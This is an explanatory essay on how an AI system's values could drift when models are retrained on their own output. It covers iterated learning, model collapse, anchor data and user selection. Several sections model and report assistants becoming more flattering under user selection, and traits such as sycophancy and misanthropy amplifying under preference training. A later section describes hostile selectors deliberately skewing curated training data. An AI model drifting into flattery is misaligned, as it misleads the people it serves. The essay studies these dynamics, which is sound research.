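Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested the convergence result in *Iterated Learning* using chains of people. Each person had to learn how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. The chains ended up reflecting the learners' own leanings, as the theory predicts.

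### Whether language models fit the theorem

The theorem assumes that every learner in the chain has the same prior and knows how hypotheses give rise to data. Whether AI systems meet the first condition depends on how developers build the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, met it by restarting from the same base model in every generation and training it on the previous generation's text. They treat the base model's leanings as the prior, but describe the match with the theory as a structural correspondence and not a formal equivalence.

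Dreaming also comes fairly close to this, as long as the developer keeps the same model. Each dream can then apply the same leanings to a new set of sessions, while the notes change from one dream to the next. But in Cursor's loop, each version of Composer inherits weights that earlier updates have changed. Because the learner changes, the chain may have no fixed prior to converge to.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) provides some evidence that a starting model can matter in this way. Le compared the loss of rare words in retraining chains with what pure resampling of word frequencies would predict. For a simple model that counts three-word sequences, the share of rare words that survived stayed within about 3 percentage points of the prediction. For OPT-125M, which restarted from its original weights in each generation, 59 percent of rare words survived ten generations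 of training on the model's own output, compared with a predicted 33 percent. Le suggests that the original weights probably kept supplying words that the chain had lost. This evidence covers only vocabulary, but it suggests that pure resampling can be a poor model for systems that return to the same pretrained weights.

The theorem also fails if a chain can't move between hypotheses. If candour and comfort never called for the same response and no teacher ever made a mistake, each learner would copy the first learner's policy perfectly, and the prior would have no effect, however strong.

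### Anchoring the chain

The third chain goes back to learners without expectations but adds anchor data. In every generation, a share a of the data comes from outside and still reflects the original average m(0). The rest comes from the latest model, whose average is m(t). The next average is then

m(t+1) = (1 − a)·m(t) + a·m(0) + noise

Without the noise, the distance from the start would shrink by the same proportion in each generation. The noise comes from sampling n answers, and has variance 1/n if the answers have a standard deviation of 1. (It is reasonable to hold the spread constant here because the outside data also replace spread that the chain loses.) The variance of the displacement, D, therefore changes according to D(t+1) = (1 − a)²D(t) + 1/n. It levels off when the pull removes as much variance as the noise adds:

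D = (1/n) / [1 − (1 − a)²]

For a = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053, so the standard deviation is about 0.23. The standard deviation gets close to this value in ten generations, and the chain then fluctuates around its starting point indefinitely. If only 1 percent of the data come from outside, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.71. Sample size now affects the final distance as well as the speed. With 1,000 answers and 10 percent outside data, the standard deviation levels off at 0.07.

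Anchor data can also bring back a yes-or-no trait that has disappeared. Le compares these outside examples to migrants who bring lost gene variants into a population. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves for the Gaussian case that when a chain also keeps all its earlier data, any fixed share of outside data brings the average back to its original value in the long run.

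In continuous time, an anchored chain becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this as a balance between random disturbances and a pull towards a fixed point, with the pull strengthening with distance. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that a similar process fits the way language models' responses diverge from a reference over a conversation. The further the responses had diverged, the less the divergence tended to grow in the next turn, with a correlation stronger than −0.7. But independent random scatter around a constant level would also give a correlation of about −0.7. The result therefore counts against a pure random walk, but is weaker evidence that something pulls the responses back.

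So far the outside data have had the same average as the original model. If their average is different, it replaces m(0) in the formula, and the chain moves towards it. Suppose an assistant starts out candid in 90 percent of cases, and 10 percent of each generation's data comes from people who are candid in 60 percent. The gap between the assistant and these people would halve about every seven generations, and the assistant would end up near 60 percent.

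### Comparing the predictions

The table applies all three models to the same trait. Each chain starts with 90 percent candid answers and uses samples of 100. The learners with expectations sample from their posteriors and use the prior described above, which is centred on 50 percent and worth 10 observations. The anchored chain gets 10 percent of its data from the original source. Each cell gives the average share of candid answers across many chains, and then the standard deviation between chains in percentage points.

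| Generations | Copying only | Learners with expectations | Anchored chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% ± 9 | 65% ± 13 | 90% ± 6 |
| 100 | 90% ± 24 | 50% ± 15 | 90% ± 7 |
| 1,000 | 90% ± 30 | 50% ± 15 | 90% ± 7 |

Copying produces a random walk that ends when the trait becomes universal or vanishes. Learners with expectations pull the trait toward an attractor. In an anchored chain, each copy stays near its own starting point if it is anchored to its own original data, so the chain fits neither pattern. If all copies share one reference set, they converge on it, and the anchor is also an attractor.

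A prior and an anchor can have nearly the same effect. When a learner sees 100 answers, a prior worth 10 observations closes about 9 percent of the gap each generation, and an anchor that makes up a tenth of the data closes 10 percent. Someone who saw only how the value changed over time would struggle to tell them apart. The difference still matters to a developer, who can replace a reference set much more easily than remove a leaning from a model.

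The form of the prediction therefore depends on the prior, the anchor and the sample size, which a statement such as "small changes build up" does not specify. That statement also omits selection, which can push a value in a direction that none of these chains would take. The formulas are not specific to values and would apply equally to the share of answers that contain a semicolon.

This makes it risky to apply a result about one trait to another, even within the same model. Developers deliberately train assistants to be honest and tactful but probably don't train their use of semicolons, so a model may have much stronger leanings about honesty and tact than about punctuation. An experiment in which punctuation drifts at random wouldn't show that honesty does too.

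### Whether a value is one number

All of this assumes that a single number can represent a value. That seems reasonable for a narrow question, such as how often the travel assistant books the cheaper flight, but more doubtful for candour. An assistant might be candid in 90 percent of answers about medicine and 90 percent of answers about poetry. If the first figure rose to 100 and the second fell to 80, the overall share could stay at 90 percent and not reflect either change.

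The order of the answers can matter too. Crutchfield and Whalen compare a fair coin with a process that strictly alternates between two outcomes. Both produce each outcome half the time, so a learner who only counted outcomes couldn't tell them apart. A learner who looks for patterns can recover the alternation from any reasonably long sample and pass it on intact. The alternating process therefore never drifts, while the coin ends up producing only heads or only tails. In other chains, the pattern itself changes as dependencies between outcomes appear or disappear. An assistant's pattern might be to answer gently at first and candidly if the user asks again.

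Riis's analysis shows that a model that takes context into account can have many stable outcomes. He considers generators that predict each symbol from the few before it, and removes random errors by letting the amount of text grow without limit. Even with only two symbols and a memory of the previous two, it takes four numbers to specify a generator's stable state. That count grows rapidly with the size of the alphabet and the length of the memory. Two generators could have the same overall share of candid answers and still be stable in quite different states.

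Systems also have more than one value. If 20 traits each appear in 90 percent of answers and drift independently by copying alone, each has a 90 percent chance of becoming universal, but the chance that all 20 do is only 12 percent. On average, two vanish. An assistant's traits are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance of keeping all 20 could be higher or lower. Still, a researcher who followed one trait and saw it become universal would have learned little about the rest.

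## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Model collapse became famous through an experiment that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024, in which a chain of language models, each trained on the previous one's output, ended up producing text about jackrabbits. Later researchers have kept the basic design but varied which data each generation sees, how the software picks words, and which weights each new model starts from. Depending on those choices, a chain can collapse in three generations or barely change in twenty.

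### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues cut their Wikipedia articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and each generation's model wrote a 64-token continuation of each block. Each artificial dataset was therefore as large as the original. In one version, the continuations replaced all the original text. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text. The team ran each version five times.

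Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on real articles lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. When the team penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

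The damage was limited, though. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 preprint's graph, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

The procedure also makes it hard to know what caused the change. Every later generation started from a model trained on the real articles and took its prompts from them, so some human influence remained even in the all-synthetic version. But the models generated text with beam search, which favours common wording in every round because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling words in proportion to their probability.

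Keeping only a model's most probable output can greatly increase the loss of rare words. Le retrained OPT-125M on its own output for ten generations, keeping half of the output each time. The model retained 57 percent of its rare words when Le kept a random half, but only 5 percent when Le kept the half that the model rated most probable.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two kinds of model chain, those that replace their training data at each step and those that add to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each trained model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model trained only on that collection in the first kind of chain, and on that collection plus everything before it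 in the second. Every model was trained from scratch.

With replacement, the error on held-out stories kept rising, and by the eighth generation one model was writing words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with an equally large but fully synthetic collection. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the benefit did not come from quantity alone.

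When the team trained an image generator on celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied by gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit of accumulating data using linear regression. When each new batch replaces the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so the random error it adds has a hundredth of the usual variance. The total error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, so it stays below about 1.65 times the first model's error for any number of generations. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same bound holds for a wide family of statistical models when samples are large.

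For the candour scores, with 100 new answers per generation, accumulation would keep the standard deviation of the drift below about 0.13 times that of the answers. Replacement can bring the ratio to 1.00 after 100 generations. Nothing pulls the accumulating chain back to its starting value, but its steps become so small that it effectively stops nearby.

A consistent bias is harder to limit. Suppose each model's answers are, on average, 0.05 points more comforting than its training data, on the scale from 0 to 10. After 100 generations, replacement would move the average by 5 points and accumulation by only about 0.2. But drift under accumulation would still grow without limit, with the logarithm of the number of generations.

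Deployed systems may not accumulate their data. Schaeffer and colleagues are discussing pretraining, the initial training on huge text collections, when they argue that developers keep old data. Cursor's loop deliberately uses recent data from the current version of Composer, and a dream replaces outdated notes with the latest ones. Both look more like replacement than accumulation, with users supplying fresh data.

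### Eight meanings of collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that even 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse and that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent it.

Dohmatob and colleagues analyze a regression problem in which a fixed share of the training examples follows a different rule from the rest. They call all such examples synthetic, whatever their origin. As the dataset grows, ordinary sampling error disappears, but an extra error proportional to the square of the synthetic share remains. With 1 percent synthetic data, this extra error is one ten-thousandth of what fully synthetic data would cause. They count this as collapse, even if the remaining error is tiny, because adding data stops helping.

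Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, note that this setting involves no chain of generations. For chains that accumulate data, they proved that models can stay close to the original distribution even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The result holds if each generation adds enough samples and the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. They expect neural networks to meet the smoothness conditions at least approximately. They also constructed cases that violate these conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the next has a fixed chance of failing badly, even though the training set still includes the original data.

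Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "collapse". The table lists the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, each with a possible counterpart for an AI system's values.

| What counts as collapse | Possible counterpart in values |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises fast and severely | An abrupt change in priorities |
| Error rises at all | Any change in priorities |
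| Error grows without limit | Priorities move ever further from the original |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | The assistant strikes the same balance in every situation |
| More data stop helping as much as they should | None that is obvious |
| Major types of real data vanish or blur together | Separate policies for medicine and poetry merge into one |
| Rare data vanish | A consideration that seldom comes up, such as wheelchair access, drops out |
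| Output appears that has no basis in real data | The assistant develops a priority that nobody taught it |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keep helping, so both groups can be right. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a disagreement over one graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't call it collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

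Even if researchers settled all of these disagreements, they might still not know which way a value would move. If an assistant went from being candid 90 percent of the time to 70 percent, the change would appear as at most a modest rise in error under most of these definitions.

### What disappears first

Guo and colleagues tracked grammar over ten generations of retraining, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more than 50 times the size of OPT-125M. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on that text. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

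The researchers sorted 50 types of sentence construction into groups by frequency and measured the variety within each group as entropy. By generation ten, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely structural patterns such as simple transitive sentences. Regular verb forms also displaced irregular ones. Rare forms such as "wrung" had given way to regular ones such as "wringed" by generation three, while the common "went" mostly survived.

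These chains moved consistently towards common and regular language. Guo and colleagues also looked for convergence from different starting points by measuring how closely similarity in meaning goes with similarity in sentence structure, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The measure started at 0.41 for a chain that began with natural text and 0.52 for one that began with artificially regular text. After ten generations, the values were 0.31 and 0.33, which Guo and colleagues consider consistent with convergence to the base model's prior.

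This may point to an attractor, but both chains finished below where they started, and the natural-text chain was still falling between generations seven and ten. Any process that degrades both chains towards a low score could produce the same numbers. A stronger test would also start a chain below 0.31 to see whether it rises, and would continue until the scores flatten out.

Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages made almost no difference. Keeping the 70 percent that a larger model rated highest for consistency and for how well a reader could recover the content gave a final score of 0.48. It also reduced the decline in irregular verb forms from 43 to 15 percent. But a passage can rate highly on both criteria and still express a changed value.

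Fresh human text helps in a different way. Le trained a simple word-sequence model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then retrained it for 12 generations. The training data kept 20 percent of its rare words without fresh text, 49 percent with 10 percent fresh text, and 75 percent with 30 percent. The 10 percent of fresh text contained only 15 percent of the rare words on its own. The training data kept more than that because each generation also passed on some of the words it had received earlier.

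In the same way, a small but steady supply of outside examples might preserve a rarely used value. But Le also argues that this supply isn't really independent of the models, because people who ask a model instead of finding something out themselves put the model's answers into what they write. If people also adopt an assistant's priorities, their writing does less to preserve the value.

### Reused random numbers

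Some dramatic collapses may come from a software setting. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, so using the same seed repeats the same draws. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a program for running language models, applies identical draws to every prompt in a batch when the user sets one seed for the whole batch. If the researcher reuses that seed for the next generation of the model, the draws again favour the same words, which training has already made more likely.

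Liu and Han retrained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 2,100 texts per generation that each model had written itself. In one of them, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations when they reused a single random seed. The share ended at 95 percent when they changed the shared seed in each generation, and stayed above 99 percent when they gave every prompt its own seed. Reusing a seed caused similar losses in six other models, and separate seeds prevented all of these losses.

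Three generations of retraining changed the weights of StableLM-2-1.6B. One phrase had come to fill every sample in that model's chain, and it still appeared in 46 percent of samples after Liu and Han switched the model to separate seeds.

Liu and Han found signs of the same seeding problem in one published experiment but didn't check how many others it affects. The problem probably doesn't explain the jackrabbit output, because beam search normally involves no random draws.

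Random errors that differ each time mostly cancel out, but an error that repeats adds up, much as the quirk in Composer's reward did. Several chains run with the same seed could therefore all converge on similar phrases and be mistaken for evidence of an attractor in the models, even though another seed would have led to different phrases.

The models still changed when the seed was not reused. In five models, perplexity rose by between a third and about 100 percent over three generations. The other three lost coherence. Granite-3.3-2B wrote incoherent text by generation two, and 93 percent of its samples contained long runs of symbols by generation three. It still scored almost perfectly on the measure of distinct sequences, because each piece of nonsense was different. A test for values could fail in the same way. For instance, a model could score as less sycophantic because its replies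 are no longer intelligible. Liu and Han ran only one chain for most conditions, so the differences between models are less certain than the effect of the seed.

### Restarting and continuing

In most of these experiments, each generation starts from the same base model, or an untrained one, and trains on the previous generation's text, so a change can pass to the next generation only through the text. Guo and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of the data from the effect of changing weights.

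In a continuing chain, each generation is instead made by training the previous generation's model further. Changes in the weights can then build up even if they barely show in the text, and nothing restores the base model's original tendencies. Continual learning after release, including Cursor's five-hour loop, resembles this design, while building Composer 2.5 was more like a restart.

Liu and Han ran both kinds of chain, as did Le. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and retrained OPT-125M on statements about where they lived. In the results below, 30 percent of the statements in each generation were fresh. In a separate experiment, Le used abstracts of research papers written after OPT-125M's original training.

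| | Restarted from the base model | Continued from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct four-word sequences after three generations (Liu and Han) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Correct answers when the invented people never move (Le) | 19% | 65% |
| Outdated answers when 40 percent of them move each generation (Le) | 8% | 21% |
| Probability given to rare words in the abstracts, relative to a chain trained only on human text (Le) | 62%, roughly steady | 44%, still falling |

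Liu and Han's single continuing chain behaved almost exactly like the restarted one. In Le's experiments, continuing helped the model retain facts that kept appearing in its training data, but it also preserved facts that were no longer true and weakened the model's knowledge of rare words that the base model had known. If values follow the same pattern, a system that keeps learning would retain priorities it uses every week, including some its users have abandoned, and gradually lose those that rarely come up.

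### Whether minority values behave like rare words

Shumailov and colleagues note that improbable events often matter to marginalised groups, so a model that loses information about such events may treat those groups less fairly. The same argument can apply to values. If few people in the training data hold a view, or a consideration seldom affects a decision, the data contain few examples of it, and a chain can lose it by chance. Values that appear only in certain situations may be especially fragile, since context-dependent constructions disappeared first in Guo and colleagues' chains.

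However, sampling alone removes only very rare things from a large dataset. In a batch of 50,000 passages, a consideration that appears in one passage in 10,000 would turn up about five times and be missing less than 1 percent of the time. One that appears in one passage in 50,000 would be missing 37 percent of the time. An agent that condenses 100 sessions into notes is much more likely to lose a rare consideration than a developer who trains on millions of conversations.

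A value also differs from a word because it can be expressed in many ways. A chain of models preserves the word "wrung" only if the models keep producing it. But an assistant can show concern for disabled travellers by asking about lifts, choosing a hotel near the station or warning about cobbled streets. If one of these habits disappears, the next model may still learn to care about access from the others. Deliberate training may also make values such as honesty much firmer than would be expected from their share of the text.

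The analogy seems strongest for narrow considerations that depend on a specific cue, and weakest for honesty or tact, which affect a large share of conversations. An assistant could also forget a minority's views without changing its own priorities. For example, it might no longer be able to explain a small religion's dietary rules but still try to respect them.

### Experiments that follow traits

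A few experiments measure something closer to a value in every generation. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether models identify people's professions from biographies equally well for men and women. It reports that the gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 in a chain that trained repeatedly on human text, but reached about 14 to 20 in chains that trained on synthetic text, so repeated training alone cannot explain the difference. However, a gap in accuracy does not show how a model chooses between competing considerations. The model may have become worse at recognising some people's professions without favouring anyone.

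Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They first trained each model on examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They then retrained the models on their own replies to people's personal dilemmas, and another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100 in each generation. In their main imitation experiments, every generation restarted from the original model.

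The traits mostly held steady or faded. Of 270 trials with free-form documents, only 12 showed amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later. The amplification was also hard to reproduce. The "lucky" trait grew when they used 24 examples to instil it, but fell almost to zero when they used 26. When they repeated the successful run ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew in the same way. Where it did grow, the final replies were mostly strings of lucky emojis.

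Larger samples made traits more stable, and some traits persisted for at least 20 generations. These results don't rule out a slow return to the base model's leanings. If each generation learned from 1,000 examples and had a prior worth 10 observations, 20 generations would close only 18 percent of the gap. A trait that started 60 points above the base model's level would fall by 11 points, less than the 15 points that Roe and colleagues required to distinguish a change from noise in their scores.

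Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a much older model, on its own political articles and found that its political bias grew. So retraining a model on its own output can strengthen a slant in some settings, though this mostly didn't happen with the newer models Roe and colleagues tested.

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to represent users who always like the newest version best. When each generation continued from the last, traits often grew, in some runs to an extreme. The replies mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. This growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model. Because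 the simulated users determined the direction of change, the experiment doesn't show whether real users would shift traits the same way. But it suggests that restarting can stop the effects of a consistent preference from accumulating, so the many restarted chains are a poor guide to systems that never restart.

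## What rewards and human selection do to a chain

Real users are less consistent than Roe and colleagues' simulated ones, who always preferred the newest model. But even a slight preference can move a chain a long way if it points in the same direction every generation.

### A slight preference for flattery

Suppose an assistant gives two independent replies to every request. The user keeps one, and the next model trains only on the replies users kept. Each reply is either flattering or candid. When users see one of each, they choose the flattering reply 55 percent of the time.

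If a share p of the replies are flattering, the next generation's share can be worked out in three steps:

1. Both replies are flattering with probability p², and the user then keeps a flattering one whichever they choose.
2. The user sees one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and keeps the flattering one 55 percent of the time.
3. The new share is p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to p + 0.1p(1 − p).

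If users had no preference, the expected share would stay at p. With this preference, flattery rises from 10 to 90 percent of replies in about 44 generations, though never by more than 2.5 percentage points in one generation.

Chance still plays a part when few replies survive. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the probability that a trait eventually takes over completely. If users keep 100 replies per generation and have no preference, flattery that starts in 10 percent of replies takes over with probability 0.10. With the 55 percent preference, the probability is about 0.86. If users chose flattery only 50.5 percent of the time, the probability would be about 0.21, so chance would mostly decide the outcome.

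With 10,000 replies per generation, though, even the 50.5 percent preference makes flattery almost certain to take over, because larger samples reduce random drift and make selection more reliable. For a developer who trains on millions of conversations, a slight preference that most users share is therefore a bigger risk than sampling error.

### The theorem about chosen outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) present the general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, shows a user four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects such enlarged images, and later models can train on them.

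In their model, each output x has a reward r(x) for how much users like it. A user sees K outputs and picks one, with probability proportional to e^r(x). In the flattery example, K is 2 and the flattering reply's reward is about 0.2 higher than the other's, since e^0.2 is roughly 55/45. The next model reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every generation by at least

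(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible value of e^r)

The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. In the long run it approaches the highest reward the first model could produce, and the variance of the reward falls to zero.

If the first model produces some outputs with the highest reward, the chain converges to only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. For example, if users liked short and long flattery equally and preferred both to anything else, they would end up with only flattery, in the original mix of lengths. Selection removes variety only in what users care about. It can make a very rare behaviour universal, but it can't create one that the first model never shows.

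Showing users more options speeds this up. With the same difference in reward, flattery would go from 10 to 90 percent in about 29 generations if users chose from four replies, and in about 22 if they chose from a very large number. The second case is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train assistants. RLHF maximises a reward based on people's choices, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. After t rounds of selection, the chain matches the result of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t, so each extra round is equivalent to lowering that weight.

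Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem by training an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When they selected for pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. They then selected for pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the category. The categories' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

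The second experiment is probably more relevant to values. If users prefer replies that sound confident, and honest replies admit doubt more often, honesty would decline along with the admissions of doubt, even if users never chose against honesty itself.

The theorem assumes that users' tastes stay fixed and that each model has no bias of its own. Selection may have less effect on a model that restarts from the same base model each generation. For example, if the base model's prior is 10 percent flattery and carries the weight of 10 observations against 100 new replies, flattery would level off at around 32 percent. This fits Roe and colleagues' finding that restarting mostly stopped the growth caused by their simulated users.

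### How much outside data it takes

Without selection, any steady supply of anchor data keeps a chain near its starting point on average. With selection, the amount matters much more. Suppose that a share a of each generation's training data comes from outside and is always 10 percent flattering, like the original model. The flattering share then settles where

p = (1 − a)[p + 0.1p(1 − p)] + 0.1a

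This gives a share of about 57 percent with 5 percent outside data, and about 15 percent with 20 percent outside data. The table also shows the result for stronger preferences.

| Outside data | Users choose flattery 55% of the time | 70% of the time | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 57% | 88% | 95% |
| 10% | 28% | 76% | 90% |
| 20% | 15% | 50% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 15% | 32% |

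Cleaner outside data would not keep flattery rare if the outside share were too small. With the 55 percent preference and a 5 percent outside share, flattery would still settle near 47 percent even if the outside data contained almost none, because it spreads among the model's own replies faster than the outside data dilute it. To keep a rare trait rare, the outside share has to exceed s/(1 + s), where s is the difference between how often users choose the trait and how often they reject it. For a 55 percent preference, s is 0.1, so the threshold is about 9 percent. If users choose flattery every time, s is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent.

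This agrees with a guarantee that Ferbach and colleagues proved for any reward. When users choose between two outputs, the chain stays within a fixed distance of the outside data if those data make up more than half of the total. When users choose among four, the share must be more than three quarters. These thresholds hold even for the strongest possible preferences, so a smaller share can be enough when preferences are weak, as in the first column of the table.

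Even above the threshold, the chain does not return to its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the chain starts from the outside data's distribution, the average of e^r stays above its initial level in every later generation, unless all outputs have the same reward. So some fresh data can slow or limit the change in a value without preserving the original value.

### When users' tastes follow the model

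People who use an assistant every day may come to like what it gives them. Wei, Xie and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (October 2026). In their setup, users' preferences move a little towards the generative model's average output after every round of training.

Without outside data, the system has many possible end states. In each one, the model produces only one kind of output, which users have come to prefer. Any kind of output can displace the others if it starts out common enough and users already like it enough. In the experiments, a generator whose users initially preferred aeroplanes went from about 10 percent aeroplanes to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the same generator moved towards cats.

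With enough outside data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. When outside pictures made up 90 percent of the training data, the aeroplane and cat versions both stayed close to an even mix of categories. The theorem's condition is extremely conservative, because with preferences as strong as those in the experiments, it would allow fewer than one synthetic example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects the worst case.

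Choosing outside data carefully can partly make up for having less of it. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four picture categories above 8 percent. An even mix of outside pictures failed when it made up half the training data, but a mix weighted towards the categories that needed protection succeeded with only a third. They also tested the theory with GPT-2 on news topics, though neither news topics nor picture categories are values.

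If assistants behave similarly, two companies could deploy the same model and end up with assistants that have different values, because one company's first users liked bluntness and the other's liked reassurance. An observer might mistake the growing difference for a random walk. Repeating each deployment from the same starting point would help distinguish selection from a random walk, since selection would usually lead to the same result again.

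### When users are inconsistent

Selection also depends on people making roughly the same choice each time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

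On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and they were less consistent when the comparison involved more trade-offs. If these changes are random, they weaken selection but don't reverse it. For example, if one in ten choices in the flattery example were flipped at random, the preference for flattery would fall from 55 to 54 percent, and flattery would take about 55 generations instead of 44 to go from 10 to 90 percent.

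Some changes were not random. About half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer considerations in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people might have been getting tired, or might have worked out what mattered most to them. It's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. A system that learned from the later choices would weigh fewer considerations in either case, but it would be following a considered change of mind only if people had worked out what mattered most to them.

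The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. For the least consistent participants, models trained on one session mostly became less accurate over time. This study measures something close to values, since the comparisons put moral considerations in conflict. But these are people's values, and the researchers did not retrain an AI system over several generations.

### When some selectors are hostile

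*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies what would happen if a company paid people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform and the competitor then trained on those choices. Wei and Zhang found that the chain still reaches what ordinary users want if the hostile selectors' rewards tend to be high where ordinary users' rewards are high, but that this is not guaranteed if the two are negatively correlated.

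In an experiment with CIFAR-10, simulated users preferred some image categories to others, and an attacker reversed 20 percent of their recorded choices. When the attacker picked which choices to reverse, the generator came to produce mostly the categories users liked least. Reversing choices at random gave results that varied a lot between runs. Adding real pictures pulled the generator back towards the mix of categories in those pictures, not towards what users preferred.

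A weak preference is especially easy to overturn. In the flattery example, if slightly more than 9 percent of selectors always chose the candid reply, flattery would win fewer than half of the mixed pairs and start to decline. These selectors could be reviewers whom a developer employs for this purpose.

### When models learn from each other

Two groups of users can also interfere with each other if their models share data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (May 2026), Zhang, Wei and Zhang trained two image generators together. They selected warm-coloured pictures for one and cool-coloured pictures for the other, and half of each generator's training data was real.

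Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm generator's training data. This made its pictures score higher for warmth when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lower in a setting where that share was larger. The added pictures counted as human-selected, but many reflected the other group's taste.

Zhang and colleagues also give a small numerical example in which selected data that point in the right direction still do harm, purely because of feedback between the models. But with the numbers they chose, each update overshoots by more than the last, so the experiment with warm and cool pictures is better evidence.

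In another test, researchers trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, each using only data meant for the other's task. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other model's inputs improved. A developer who tests an assistant's values only on its main task could miss a similar change elsewhere.

### What different kinds of training change

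All of these theorems describe what happens if a trait affects which outputs survive, but in practice it might not. *Value Drifts* asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration during supervised fine-tuning, and again during preference training on pairs of better and worse replies.

Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of taking a neutral position on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when it was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which most relevant replies support immigration. WildChat's replies are mostly neutral, so in both cases the model adopted the slant of its examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the WildChat replies, so its positions passed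 to the Llama model through text.

Standard preference data changed positions less, apparently because the preferred and rejected replies differed mainly in style, tone and length and rarely disagreed about the issue. With one training method, however, support for action on climate change rose by 27 percentage points, so the study's description of the changes as minimal seems too strong. A shift of that size would matter a great deal if it happened again in later rounds.

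When the researchers constructed pairs of replies that argued opposite sides, preference training could move positions much further. DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive reply was always marked as better. PPO, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, left support unchanged. So the effect of selection on a value depends on whether the chosen and rejected outputs differ in that value, and on how strongly the training method keeps the model close to its starting point.

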